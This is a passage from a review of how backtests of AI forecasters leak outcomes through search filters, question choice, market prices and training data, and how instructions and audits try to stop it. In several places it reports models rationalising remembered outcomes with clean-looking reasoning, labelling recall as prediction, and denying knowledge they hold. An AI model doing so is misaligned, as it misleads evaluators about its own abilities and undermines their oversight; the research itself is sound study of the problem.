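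Individual models varied widely around the average. After reading the failure lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. One lesson written by Opus described a single failure as "expected variance".

Searching the notes for suspicious names would not have identified the harmful ones. Two-thirds of Opus's failure lessons named the worse tool, but Opus never chose it. Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool in 10.5% of runs, although none of its failure lessons named that tool. In one of Grok's cases, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and Grok applied it to its first choice of tool in the next session.

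The lesson alone does not explain the effect. When the new session included the same failure lesson but showed that the last run had succeeded, the models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice. The models also chose a tool without stating a probability, so the experiment does not show how much their estimates of the tool's reliability changed.

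Two changes to the writing instructions helped. Asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%. But Mistral Large 4 stayed between 15% and 18% under all three versions of the instructions. Nakayashiki tested both changes only on failures that were due to chance, so they might also stop a model from learning when a tool has broken.

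## How do outcomes get in through search results and the choice of questions?

In most backtests, the model searches the web for evidence, and the evaluator relies on a date filter to hide everything published after the as-of date. For the budget bill, a search run in November should return only what a reader could have found in March, but it often returns more. Outcomes can also get in without any search, because the evaluator picks the questions, and sometimes writes them, after the events.

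### What date filters let through

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used 393 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that had resolved between 2021 and 2025. A model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the researchers ran them with the filter set to the day the question opened. They collected up to about 100 pages per question from each engine, and about 73,000 pages in total.

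The model gpt-oss-120b, which was told the correct answers, then scored each page from 0 (no later information that matters to the question) to 4 (reveals the answer). These are the shares of questions with at least one page at each level:

| Later information on at least one page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but possibly no help (score 1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
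| At least major evidence (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The judge was fairly reliable on the pages that mattered most, those scored 4. Two people labelled 134 pages by hand, and the judge found 18 of the 21 that they had scored 4. It also gave a 4 to five other pages, but they had scored all five as 3. The counting rule is a bigger reason for caution, because a question counts if even one page in 100 leaks. A model that reads only the top ten results would see fewer leaks than the table suggests.

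To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. The forecaster, again gpt-oss-120b, had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages without later information, about the same as with no pages (0.244). When it read only pages scored 3 or 4, its Brier score was 0.108. This comparison shows the worst case, since every question had a revealing page and the researchers had removed the harmless ones. In an ordinary backtest, the model would read a mixture of revealing and harmless pages.

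The audit could not show what the same searches would have returned at the time. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, could make that comparison because they had recorded search results for prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. After 60 of the questions had settled, they ran the same queries again with each search service's own date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released before the questions opened, then made forecasts from both sets of results:

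| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered, after settlement | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered, after settlement | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered, after settlement | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, such as a film's review score that had passed the threshold in the question. The model could not have learned these outcomes in training, so the improvement with Tavily and Exa must come from the searches. The improvement with Serper was too small to distinguish from chance. About three-quarters of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where a single final score gives the answer, so the shares may be lower for politics.

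### How later information gets past the filter

A page can change while its date stays the same. One of the audited questions, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches that had first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Other pages update automatically. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a search for a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024. The search returned the price from July 2025, which the search service had read from a live widget.

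New material may appear around an article that hasn't changed. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

A page's listed update date can also be wrong. One page listed its last update as 2020 but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether NATO would gain a member before 2024. An evaluator who relied on the listed date would have accepted the page.

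Sometimes a search result reveals the outcome by what it leaves out. For a 2021 question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no.

Ranking is the hardest of these faults to see, because every page in the results may be genuine and old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020. An article on how the Electoral College works appeared near the top, although the date had no strong link to American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. By contrast, a search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, mostly returned unremarkable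 pages about the date. These are single searches, and Paleka and colleagues present them as strong hints that today's engines rank old pages by what later became important. In a backtest of the budget bill, a search with a March cutoff might similarly rank a profile of an obscure member of parliament first because that member cast the deciding vote in June.

### Filtering the pages, and what it costs

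The simplest fix is a stricter date filter that drops every page without a date. Only 37% of the documents in Tao and colleagues' records had a date, so this filter would discard most of the evidence. It would also keep pages with false dates. *TEMPO* (2026), a study of methods for preventing leakage, found that retrieval with a hard date filter often led to more leakage than just instructing the model to respect the cutoff. In a stock-ranking task, one Qwen model's leakage rate was 5.4% with the instruction and 9.8% with filtered retrieval, because news about later price movements got through the filter.

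Evaluators therefore add a second model that reads the results and flags leaks. Alur and colleagues checked one such model by hand on 502 search results. It flagged 81, but only 16 of those leaked, so about four in five flags were false. It also missed 9 other leaks, more than a third of all the leaks in the sample.

Alur and colleagues estimated from these figures that about 1.65% of all their search results leaked, which is probably too low. The judge flagged 16% of the sample but only 5% of the full set of 4,411 results, so flagged results seem overrepresented in the sample, which makes the judge look better at finding leaks than it is. In the sample, 2.1% of the unflagged results leaked. Applying that rate to the unflagged results in the full set raises the overall estimate to about 3%.

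An agent's chance of meeting a leak grows with the number of searches it runs. Even at a rate of 1.65% per search, an agent that ran 30 searches on a question would have a 39% chance of meeting at least one, if leaks were spread evenly.

Removing the flagged results barely changed the system's Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161, when it ran on OpenAI's o3. But on another set of questions, gpt-oss-120b appeared to be the best model tested, with a score of 0.1076, until Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its news queries had returned leaks, affecting 57% of the questions. They called its performance "a mirage". An evaluator therefore can't assume that a search tool found safe with one model will be safe with another.

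*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences. Its system uses a date filter to remove most late pages with little computation, then has a model look for later information in the rest. It also stops other tools at the as-of date and blocks the websites that settle the questions, since a question's text may link to one. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks the forecast as well as the pages. Its method, TimeSPEC, splits the model's reasoning into single claims, traces each to a date, and has the model write a new answer using only the claims that pass. Neither approach can do much about ranking, because a claim from a genuine 2019 article passes every check even if the search engine chose the article because of events in 2021.

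Deleting the pages that reveal the outcome also creates a bias. Suppose that by 11 March ten articles had discussed the budget bill, six predicting that it would pass and four that it would fail. After the bill passes, editors rewrite three of the pessimistic articles to report the result. The evaluator's filter deletes those three, leaving six optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. Nothing in the remaining text reveals the outcome, but the evidence given to the model is much more one-sided than what a reader had in March, so the model will look like a better forecaster than it is. Paleka and colleagues warn of this effect. The bias would reverse if editors mostly rewrote the articles whose predictions were right, so the evaluator can't correct for it without knowing the original contents of the deleted pages.

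A narrower search avoids some of these problems. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only Wikipedia and news sources with reliable dates. For Wikipedia, the evaluator has to fetch the old revision directly. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a chess player with a cutoff of July 2024, the service used the current Wikipedia article and returned the information that he had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024.

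Paleka and colleagues propose ranking search results with either a simple method that only counts words or a language model trained before the later events. Both would probably find worse evidence. Results from Tao and colleagues give some idea of how much this could hurt forecasts. Gemini's Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.249 when it picked out documents with a keyword method instead of reading everything collected so far, though the difference could be due to chance. Storing search results while a question is still open avoids the trade-off, but this can't be done for questions that have already resolved.

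Faulty filters may have affected well-known results. In 2024, the developers of one system reported that it beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that the result did not hold up in an informal test on other questions. The review adds that wrong Google dates and confusion about the model's training cutoff could plausibly have contaminated the original result.

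### When a question can be graded too early

A question can leak its answer even if the model never searches. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already known to be no. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work this out without knowing that she died in 2022. They call this logical leakage. The question would not leak its answer in a backtest run after April 2026, because either answer could have been confirmed by then.

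The budget question is also safe, because its deadline was 30 June and the test took place in November. If the deadline had been 31 December, the evaluator could have graded the question in November only if the bill had already passed or been formally rejected. Suppose that 90% of bills that pass by the deadline do so before November, while parliament formally rejects only 20% of the others by then. The fact that the question has been graded then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of passage, which would raise a hindsight-free forecast from 30% to 66%.

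Leakage through the choice of question can be hard to spot in a revision. The clue is present from the start and can raise the earlier forecast as much as the later one, so the revision may look sensible. A leaking search result, by contrast, may reach the model between the two forecasts and make the probability jump.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset released by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 had resolved early in a way that left nothing to forecast. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, but the dataset covered only questions resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. In PROPHET, a benchmark from 2025, the share was at least 10%. If a model scores 0 on that 10% instead of the 0.2 it would have scored by forecasting, its average over the whole benchmark improves by 0.02, which is not much less than the 0.027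 gap between the best and worst of the four models in Tao and colleagues' main comparison.

The fix is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. This excludes many long-range questions, and the supply of questions is already shrinking because developers train models on ever more recent data and replace them sooner. The remaining questions are fewer and mostly short-range, so the scores are noisier and may be a poor guide to forecasts a year ahead. Alur and colleagues take an easier precaution and show the model the date a market was due to close, but not the date it actually settled. This only helps if the model does not know when the test is taking place.

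### Questions written after the event

Some researchers get around the shortage by having a model write questions from news articles. This method can produce thousands of questions on any topic, but news covers what happened far more often than what did not. Daily Oracle, a dataset by Dai and colleagues, includes the question "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Anyone asked this in October would have answered "almost certainly not", but someone who knew that the question came from a news report would say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective.

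To measure how much such clues reveal, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions from the wording alone. It was given no documents and could not have had any information about the events. For Daily Oracle, the paper's main text reports accuracy of over 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%, and the appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. On questions written by people, accuracy was only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, another forecasting platform.

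Such a dataset can also be missing questions because of how events turned out. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and nobody generates a question about its autumn 2025 revenue. In 2024 that would have been a fair question, with zero as the correct answer. A model that assumes companies survive will therefore do better in the backtest than it would have in real use.

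Adding slightly altered versions of each question that resolve the other way balances the yes and no answers, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions were still too specific. Using better models and prompts to write the questions helped only partly. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option questions right. A weak classifier like DeBERTa takes little compute to train, so it can at least be used to check a dataset first. Using only questions that people posed in advance avoids the problem, but it leaves fewer questions and skews the topics towards what forecasters enjoy, such as sport and cryptocurrency prices.

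### Copying the crowd

A model may also find someone else's forecast. Suppose a prediction market priced the budget bill at 30% on 1 March and 73% on 11 March. A model that finds the later price can report 73% and add a paragraph about the committee vote. This is not leakage, because the price was public at the as-of date. The revision may be exactly right, but it doesn't show whether the model can infer anything from a committee vote, since the traders made the inference.

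Market questions often stay open for years, so their prices and traders' comments can turn up in search results or training data. Some scoring rules reward copying these prices. ForecastBench (2025), a benchmark that collects forecasts on open questions, scores market questions against the crowd forecast until they resolve, so a model that copies the price during that period gets a nearly perfect score.

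Alur and colleagues show how copying a market price can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the best overall model in the benchmark's original results had a Brier score of 0.109 with the market price in its prompt. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it.

Evaluators can hide the market price from the model. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites, and Tao and colleagues removed every search result that showed the question's own price, which came to 6.5% of all results. But the model then loses information that a human forecaster would have used, and hiding search results does not remove prices that the model saw in training.

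Researchers can measure how much a model relies on the market price by deliberately showing it the price. When Tao and colleagues did this, the gap between Gemini's forecast and the market price shrank by about half. For example, a forecast that would have been 50% without the price would typically be about 60% if the market stood at 70%. Seeing the price improved Gemini's Brier score by 0.018, but the market's score was still better by 0.010. When a model can see the price, a rise in its probability after a news item is therefore partly the market's revision and partly its own.

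Paleka and colleagues would go further and give every model the past prices, then score only its advantage over the crowd. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard now works somewhat like this. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of its code, the leaderboard includes a reference forecaster that repeats the market price from the day forecasts were due, and uses that price's squared error to measure a question's difficulty. The date of the price matters because a market's closing price reflects everything traders learned until it closed. For models that cannot search, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore uses the last price before each model's training cutoff.

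Scoring only a system's advantage over the market has the drawback that this advantage tends to be small. On 1,610 forecasts drawn from 322 busy markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market's lacked, but it took hundreds of markets to find this improvement of 0.005 over the market alone.

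## Can a model be instructed to ignore what it learned after a date?

Even if an evaluator cleans the search results and chooses the questions carefully, a model trained after the budget vote may have learned the outcome in training. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to pretend that today is 11 March and use only information available before that date. Li, Wang and colleagues call this "simulated ignorance" in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

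Evaluators would like such an instruction to work because they are running short of usable questions, especially for comparing several models, which requires events later than all of their cutoffs. If it worked, they could test models on decades of past elections, wars and court cases.

### How far to trust a training cutoff

Using only questions that resolved after the training cutoff removes the need to tell the model to ignore what it learned, but this depends on the cutoff being right. Developers publish these dates to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that the dates don't guarantee that the training data includes nothing later. A cutoff may describe only the main body of training text, and the data on users' preferences that developers collect afterwards can contain newer information. Some developers, including Mistral, publish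 no date.

A model may also deny knowledge that it has. GPT-4o may have done this with the date of the Biden–Xi meeting, which it gave only when the prompt stated a later cutoff. The meeting was not public until 8 November, so some of the model's training data was newer than its stated cutoff of October, unless it guessed the date, which Paleka and colleagues consider possible. An event that nobody could have foreseen would make a better test.

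Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. They also note that a model may give a cutoff that is too early, yet invent events dated long after its training ended. Testing the model's recall is not conclusive either. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests in finance, points out that failing to draw out a fact does not show that the model doesn't know it.

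Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead, since most developers do not change a model's weights after release. Both precautions exclude some of the few questions that remain.

### What an instruction suppresses

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a prompt could move a model's cutoff back. They counted a success when the instruction moved the answer from the up-to-date one towards one that fitted the earlier date. These are the average results for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o:

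| Kind of question | Example and correct answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? (Joe Biden) | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? (The sound of a clock) | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? (2020, as planned) | 19.2% |

The Olympics question does not mention the pandemic, so to answer as someone in 2018 would, the model has to identify that "2021" depends on a later event. Forecasting questions often have the same difficulty. A model told that it is March may avoid writing that parliament passed the budget in June, but still give the budget a higher probability of passing because it learned in training that the government survived the summer.

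The figure of 19.2% depends heavily on the test. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only items that every model had answered correctly without the instruction. GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of them, compared with 14% for the same instruction in the original study. The rate was about 50% when the answer had to be correct for the earlier date, not just different. Having the model first restate its cutoff in one sentence raised this to 65%, while telling it to think step by step lowered it to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings back facts from after the cutoff. The best combination of model and prompt reached 71%.

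Models trained to reason at length did much better in the original study. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of the questions about consequences, against 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3. But a model can answer these questions correctly by using the knowledge it was told to ignore. It can reason that the pandemic came after 2018 and therefore answer 2020. This works when the answer is a date, but to correct a probability, the model would have to know how far its memory had moved the number. It could easily overcorrect, as Jhang's models may have done when told to set an outcome aside.

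When a model's answer fits the earlier date, the model might have given the same answer without the instruction. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnamese administrative units that a 2025 reform had merged into others. When the system prompt contained a date before the reform, every model gave only the old arrangement in 80% to 100% of cases. But 12 of the 16 also did so at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date.

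Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, therefore checked first that a model knew the later fact. One of their tasks asked for the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, while the prompt placed the model a week, a month or a year before the event. The only acceptable response was to decline. The table shows how often three models from 2024 gave the correct date anyway, with just the pretended date in the prompt and with an added instruction not to use later information:

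| Model | A week before, date only | A week before, with instruction | A year before, date only | A year before, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 12.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 86.1% | 71.7% |

Some of the difference between a week and a year could be luck, because a guess within the next few days is more likely to be right when the event is close. If the rest carries over to forecasts, it is a problem for anyone studying revisions, because the later of two as-of dates is always closer to the outcome and a model would leak more in its later forecast. Its probability would move towards the truth as the event approached, just as it would if the model were learning from the news.

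A model can have a low leakage rate without making a genuine forecast. In another *ExAnte* task, models predicted the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead. GPT-4o came within 3% of the real price 87% of the time, and the instruction cut this to 7%. But the average gap between its answers and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491. The model had mostly stopped giving the remembered price without replacing it with a sensible forecast. When the task was to list notable research papers published before a given date, the instruction did not reduce GPT-4o's leakage rate, which was 82% without it and 86% with it.

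Some of these failures may come from poor reasoning about time. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested models on historical facts they could demonstrably recall, and found that performance fell quickly as the chronological tasks became more complex. Working out everything a person could not have known on 11 March is harder than any of those tasks.

### Probabilities under instruction

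Li and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Around 200 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the rest after January 2025, the latest cutoff. Each model answered both directly and after reasoning step by step, in each case with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, models given it should have done no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

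The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much press coverage that models memorize them well.

The later questions were only slightly harder for people. Metaculus forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. The models' average gaps under the instruction were much larger, ranging from 0.064 to 0.097 depending on the type of model and prompt.

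But the human scores don't rule out every explanation other than leakage. The pretended date was the same for all questions, so a model that followed the instruction would be forecasting less than a year and a half ahead in the earlier group and more than two years ahead in the later one. The longer horizon alone could make the later questions harder for the model, though not for people who forecast soon after each question opened. More generally, Zhang and Stadie show that recency can also produce a gap between scores before and after a cutoff, so such a gap does not prove leakage.

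Comparing two models on the same questions avoids the problem of asking a model to pretend the date is earlier. The outcomes of questions from the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff (September 2024) but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's (around the end of the year). On these questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen, at 0.23 against 0.21, so greater skill is an unlikely explanation for its better score on the 2024 questions. The main text doesn't give the number of questions or a margin of error for this comparison.

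The training data also covered the weeks before many of the outcomes, so DeepSeek may have relied on reports that a deal was close or a candidate was ahead, rather than on the outcomes themselves. The distinction matters little to an evaluator who wants a forecast dated January 2023, since the instruction excluded both kinds of information.

### Can the stated reasoning reveal leakage?

If a model uses later knowledge, that knowledge might appear in its step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' reasoning on the earlier questions for anything that could not have been known on the pretended date. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36 explanations.

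Almost every explanation was clean, yet the gap remained. The three models trained specifically for reasoning had a larger gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067), although the share of clean explanations was nearly the same (98.8% against 98.2%). Li and colleagues suggest that training which rewards both correct answers and compliant explanations teaches a model to construct an argument for an answer it remembers, without mentioning the memory. Their experiment did not test this, and the three models may just remember more.

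*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial backtests, found a similar mismatch between how models label their answers and how accurate those answers are. When the prompt declared a past date, the share of answers that GPT-5 labelled as prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For events within its knowledge window, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and these were 82% accurate, compared with 39% accuracy for later events. An evaluator who trusted the labels would have mistaken recall for forecasting skill. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead labelled more of its answers as prior knowledge when given a past date, also with no change in accuracy.

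Individual explanations are hard to judge, even when one suspects a leak. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, it wrote that such ceasefires are rare, gave a starting estimate of 10% to 20%, and answered 4%. Li and colleagues think this reasoning was probably a rationalisation of a known outcome, but a well-informed person in January 2023 could have given the same argument and number.

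### Auditing an explanation claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie propose a more exact check in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. It asks which claims in an explanation came from after the as-of date and how much they influenced the answer. Suppose a model gives the budget bill 73% as of 11 March for two reasons: the finance committee has approved it, and a small coalition party dropped its objections in April. The audit then runs as follows:

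1. A model splits the explanation into single factual claims, here two.
2. It searches outside sources for the earliest date on which the public could have known each claim. The committee vote dates from 10 March and passes. The coalition party's change of mind dates from April, so it counts as leaked. When a claim gives only a year, the audit assumes 31 December.
3. The forecasting model answers again with different combinations of claims in view. Say it gives 30% with neither claim, 46% with the committee vote alone, 55% with the coalition party alone, and 73% with both.
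4. Each claim receives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. This is the average amount that the claim adds over every order in which the claims could appear. The committee vote adds 16 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The coalition party adds 25 or 27, so its value is 26.
5. The leaked share is the weight of the leaked claims divided by the weight of all claims: 26 ÷ 43, or about 60%.

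The actual method uses a prediction score instead of the probability used in this example. It also samples the combinations, because 15 claims have 32,768 of them.

This kind of audit is much more informative than a pass or fail because it measures how much each leaked claim influenced the answer. But the 30% in step 3 comes from the same model, with the same memory. If a faint recollection of the vote had already raised that figure to 60%, the audit would not detect this, because it divides up only what the stated claims add.

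Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested the measure on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of three models, and 827 that resolved after them. When the models worked without search and had only a date instruction, the leaked share on the later questions was between 0.2% and 0.6%, so there were few false alarms. On the earlier questions it was five to nine times higher, though still low in absolute terms:

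| Method, on the earlier questions | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Date-filtered search, no audit | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

TimeSPEC puts the audit inside the forecasting process. The model searches and drafts a forecast, and a supervising model removes any leaked claims. If it finds any, the forecaster searches again for other evidence and the supervising model does a second audit. The final forecast is based only on the question and the remaining claims. Qwen's Brier score was 0.161 with TimeSPEC, compared with 0.146 for unaudited search and 0.195 for the date instruction alone, so TimeSPEC kept most of the benefit of searching.

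The model that performs the last step may have learned the outcome in training, so even when it is shown only the committee vote, it can treat committee votes as very strong evidence. Zhang, Chen and Stadie acknowledge that their method blocks leaked information without removing it from the model.

*TEMPO*, by Zhang and Stadie, trains the model to avoid late claims, meaning claims from after the as-of date. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer in the group contains a late claim, each answer's reward depends only on how many late claims it contains. The reward is 1 for none, 0.61 for one, and less for each further claim. Accuracy affects the reward only when no answer in the group contains a late claim. In tests on stocks, athletes' salaries and court cases, the share of late claims was 2% to 13% with an instruction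 alone and 0.6% to 3.7% after training.

### Does a clean explanation mean a clean forecast?

The stock test, which both methods share, shows where the disagreement lies. The model has to rank five companies from the same sector by their returns over the six months from December 2019, a period that includes the start of the pandemic. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. These are the results reported in *TEMPO*, with the share of leaked claims in brackets:

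| Method | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 0.584 (5.4%) | 0.690 (12.7%) |
| TimeSPEC | 0.517 (1.7%) | 0.590 (1.5%) |
| TEMPO | 0.625 (2.5%) | 0.630 (2.4%) |
| Date instruction only, on stocks from after the cutoffs | 0.476 (0.7%) | 0.497 (0.2%) |

If the 100 sets of five stocks were independent, guessing would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55. TimeSPEC brings Qwen3-30B's score back into that range, as expected of a forecaster who had not heard of the pandemic. TEMPO's explanations are nearly as clean, but its score is well above chance.

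Zhang and Stadie take the TEMPO scores as confirmation of genuine prediction, because the scores are higher than those on stocks the model could not have known about. Yet in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, they and Chen argue that nobody in December 2019 could have anticipated the events behind these returns, and that a model that ranks the stocks well is probably using later knowledge. Li and colleagues would draw the same conclusion, because their test treats it as a sign of leakage when a model scores better on events it could have seen.

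I find the leakage explanation more plausible for the stocks. TEMPO rewards accuracy on past events that the model may have memorized, and it checks only the stated evidence. An answer earns the full reward even if it cites facts from 2019 that the model selected because it had memorized which stocks did well in 2020. The training questions also covered returns from July 2020 to June 2024, after the test's as-of date.

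Supreme Court cases are different because precedents and arguments are public long before a ruling. In the TimeSPEC experiments, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.815 on these cases with a date instruction and 0.818 with TimeSPEC, while the leaked share fell from 11.7% to 5.9%. Removing late claims did not hurt performance, which suggests that the predictions did not depend on them, although the model may instead have relied on later knowledge without stating it.

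An audit that finds an influential late claim has found a real problem and identified the forecast and the fact responsible. If it finds no such claim in the explanation, later knowledge may still have influenced the probability. The evidence from Li and colleagues indicates contamination across hundreds of forecasts, but it can't be used to identify which ones are affected.

Running the trained models on stocks from after the cutoffs would help to settle the dispute over TEMPO. The current scores for those stocks come from the untrained models, so the comparison mixes the effect of memory with the effect of training. If the trained models still scored about 0.63 on the later stocks, training would have taught them something real about ranking stocks. If they fell back to 0.5, their success on the pandemic stocks would look like memory.

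## How much of a backtest score comes from leakage?

If an evaluator can't make a model forget what it learned, the next best option is to measure how much that knowledge improved the score and correct for it. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on past events but would have scored 0.19 without leakage. The evaluator can report 0.19 and keep using the backtest. Zhang and Stadie worked out when such a correction is possible and tested their methods on models in which they had planted the outcomes.

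A backtest score can be divided into skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the evaluator wants to measure. Recency is the legitimate information a model has because a question lies close to its training cutoff. A model trained on data up to the end of August has information about the current cabinet and public finances, so it will probably forecast a vote in October better than a vote two years later, although its training data contains neither outcome. Leakage and recency are hard to separate because both depend on the cutoff. If a question resolves just before that date, the training data covers its background well and may also contain its outcome.

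### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Researchers usually check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and they treat better scores on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie applied the same comparison where leakage was impossible. For each of five leading models, they used only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and scored each forecast by how much its Brier score improved on the crowd's.

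Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have concluded that GPT-5.5, for example, remembered events that had not happened when its training ended.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so it had the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They conclude that a longer test period produces a larger gap because the model's knowledge becomes more outdated. But the shorter period also leaves fewer questions, and a gap of 0.04 is still within the margin of error for every model, so the result supports their explanation less strongly than it appears to. A change in the kind of question could also have contributed. If the stated cutoffs are right, memory of the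 outcomes did not cause the original gaps.

The check can also miss leakage that is there. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They report no "memorization cliff". The four Claude models did slightly better on questions resolved after June 2025, with Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, than on questions resolved by the end of 2024, with scores of 0.196 to 0.220.

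The later questions were easier, however. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have improved from 0.233 to 0.215 between the two periods. This 0.018 improvement is larger than the 0.014 the paper reports for Claude Opus, so Opus did slightly better on the earlier questions relative to this simple forecast. The paper also used the same two periods for every model. About 480 of the 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved before that model's cutoff of January 2026, so leakage could have improved its scores in both periods.

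The wording of the questions matters too. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,643 multi-step problems based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on problems from papers published after the models' training cutoffs than on problems from earlier papers. When models instead had to fill in words blanked out of such papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, in one set by 3.5 to 5.3 points. For 40 papers in the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, the researchers also estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and 17.5% of the multi-step problems.

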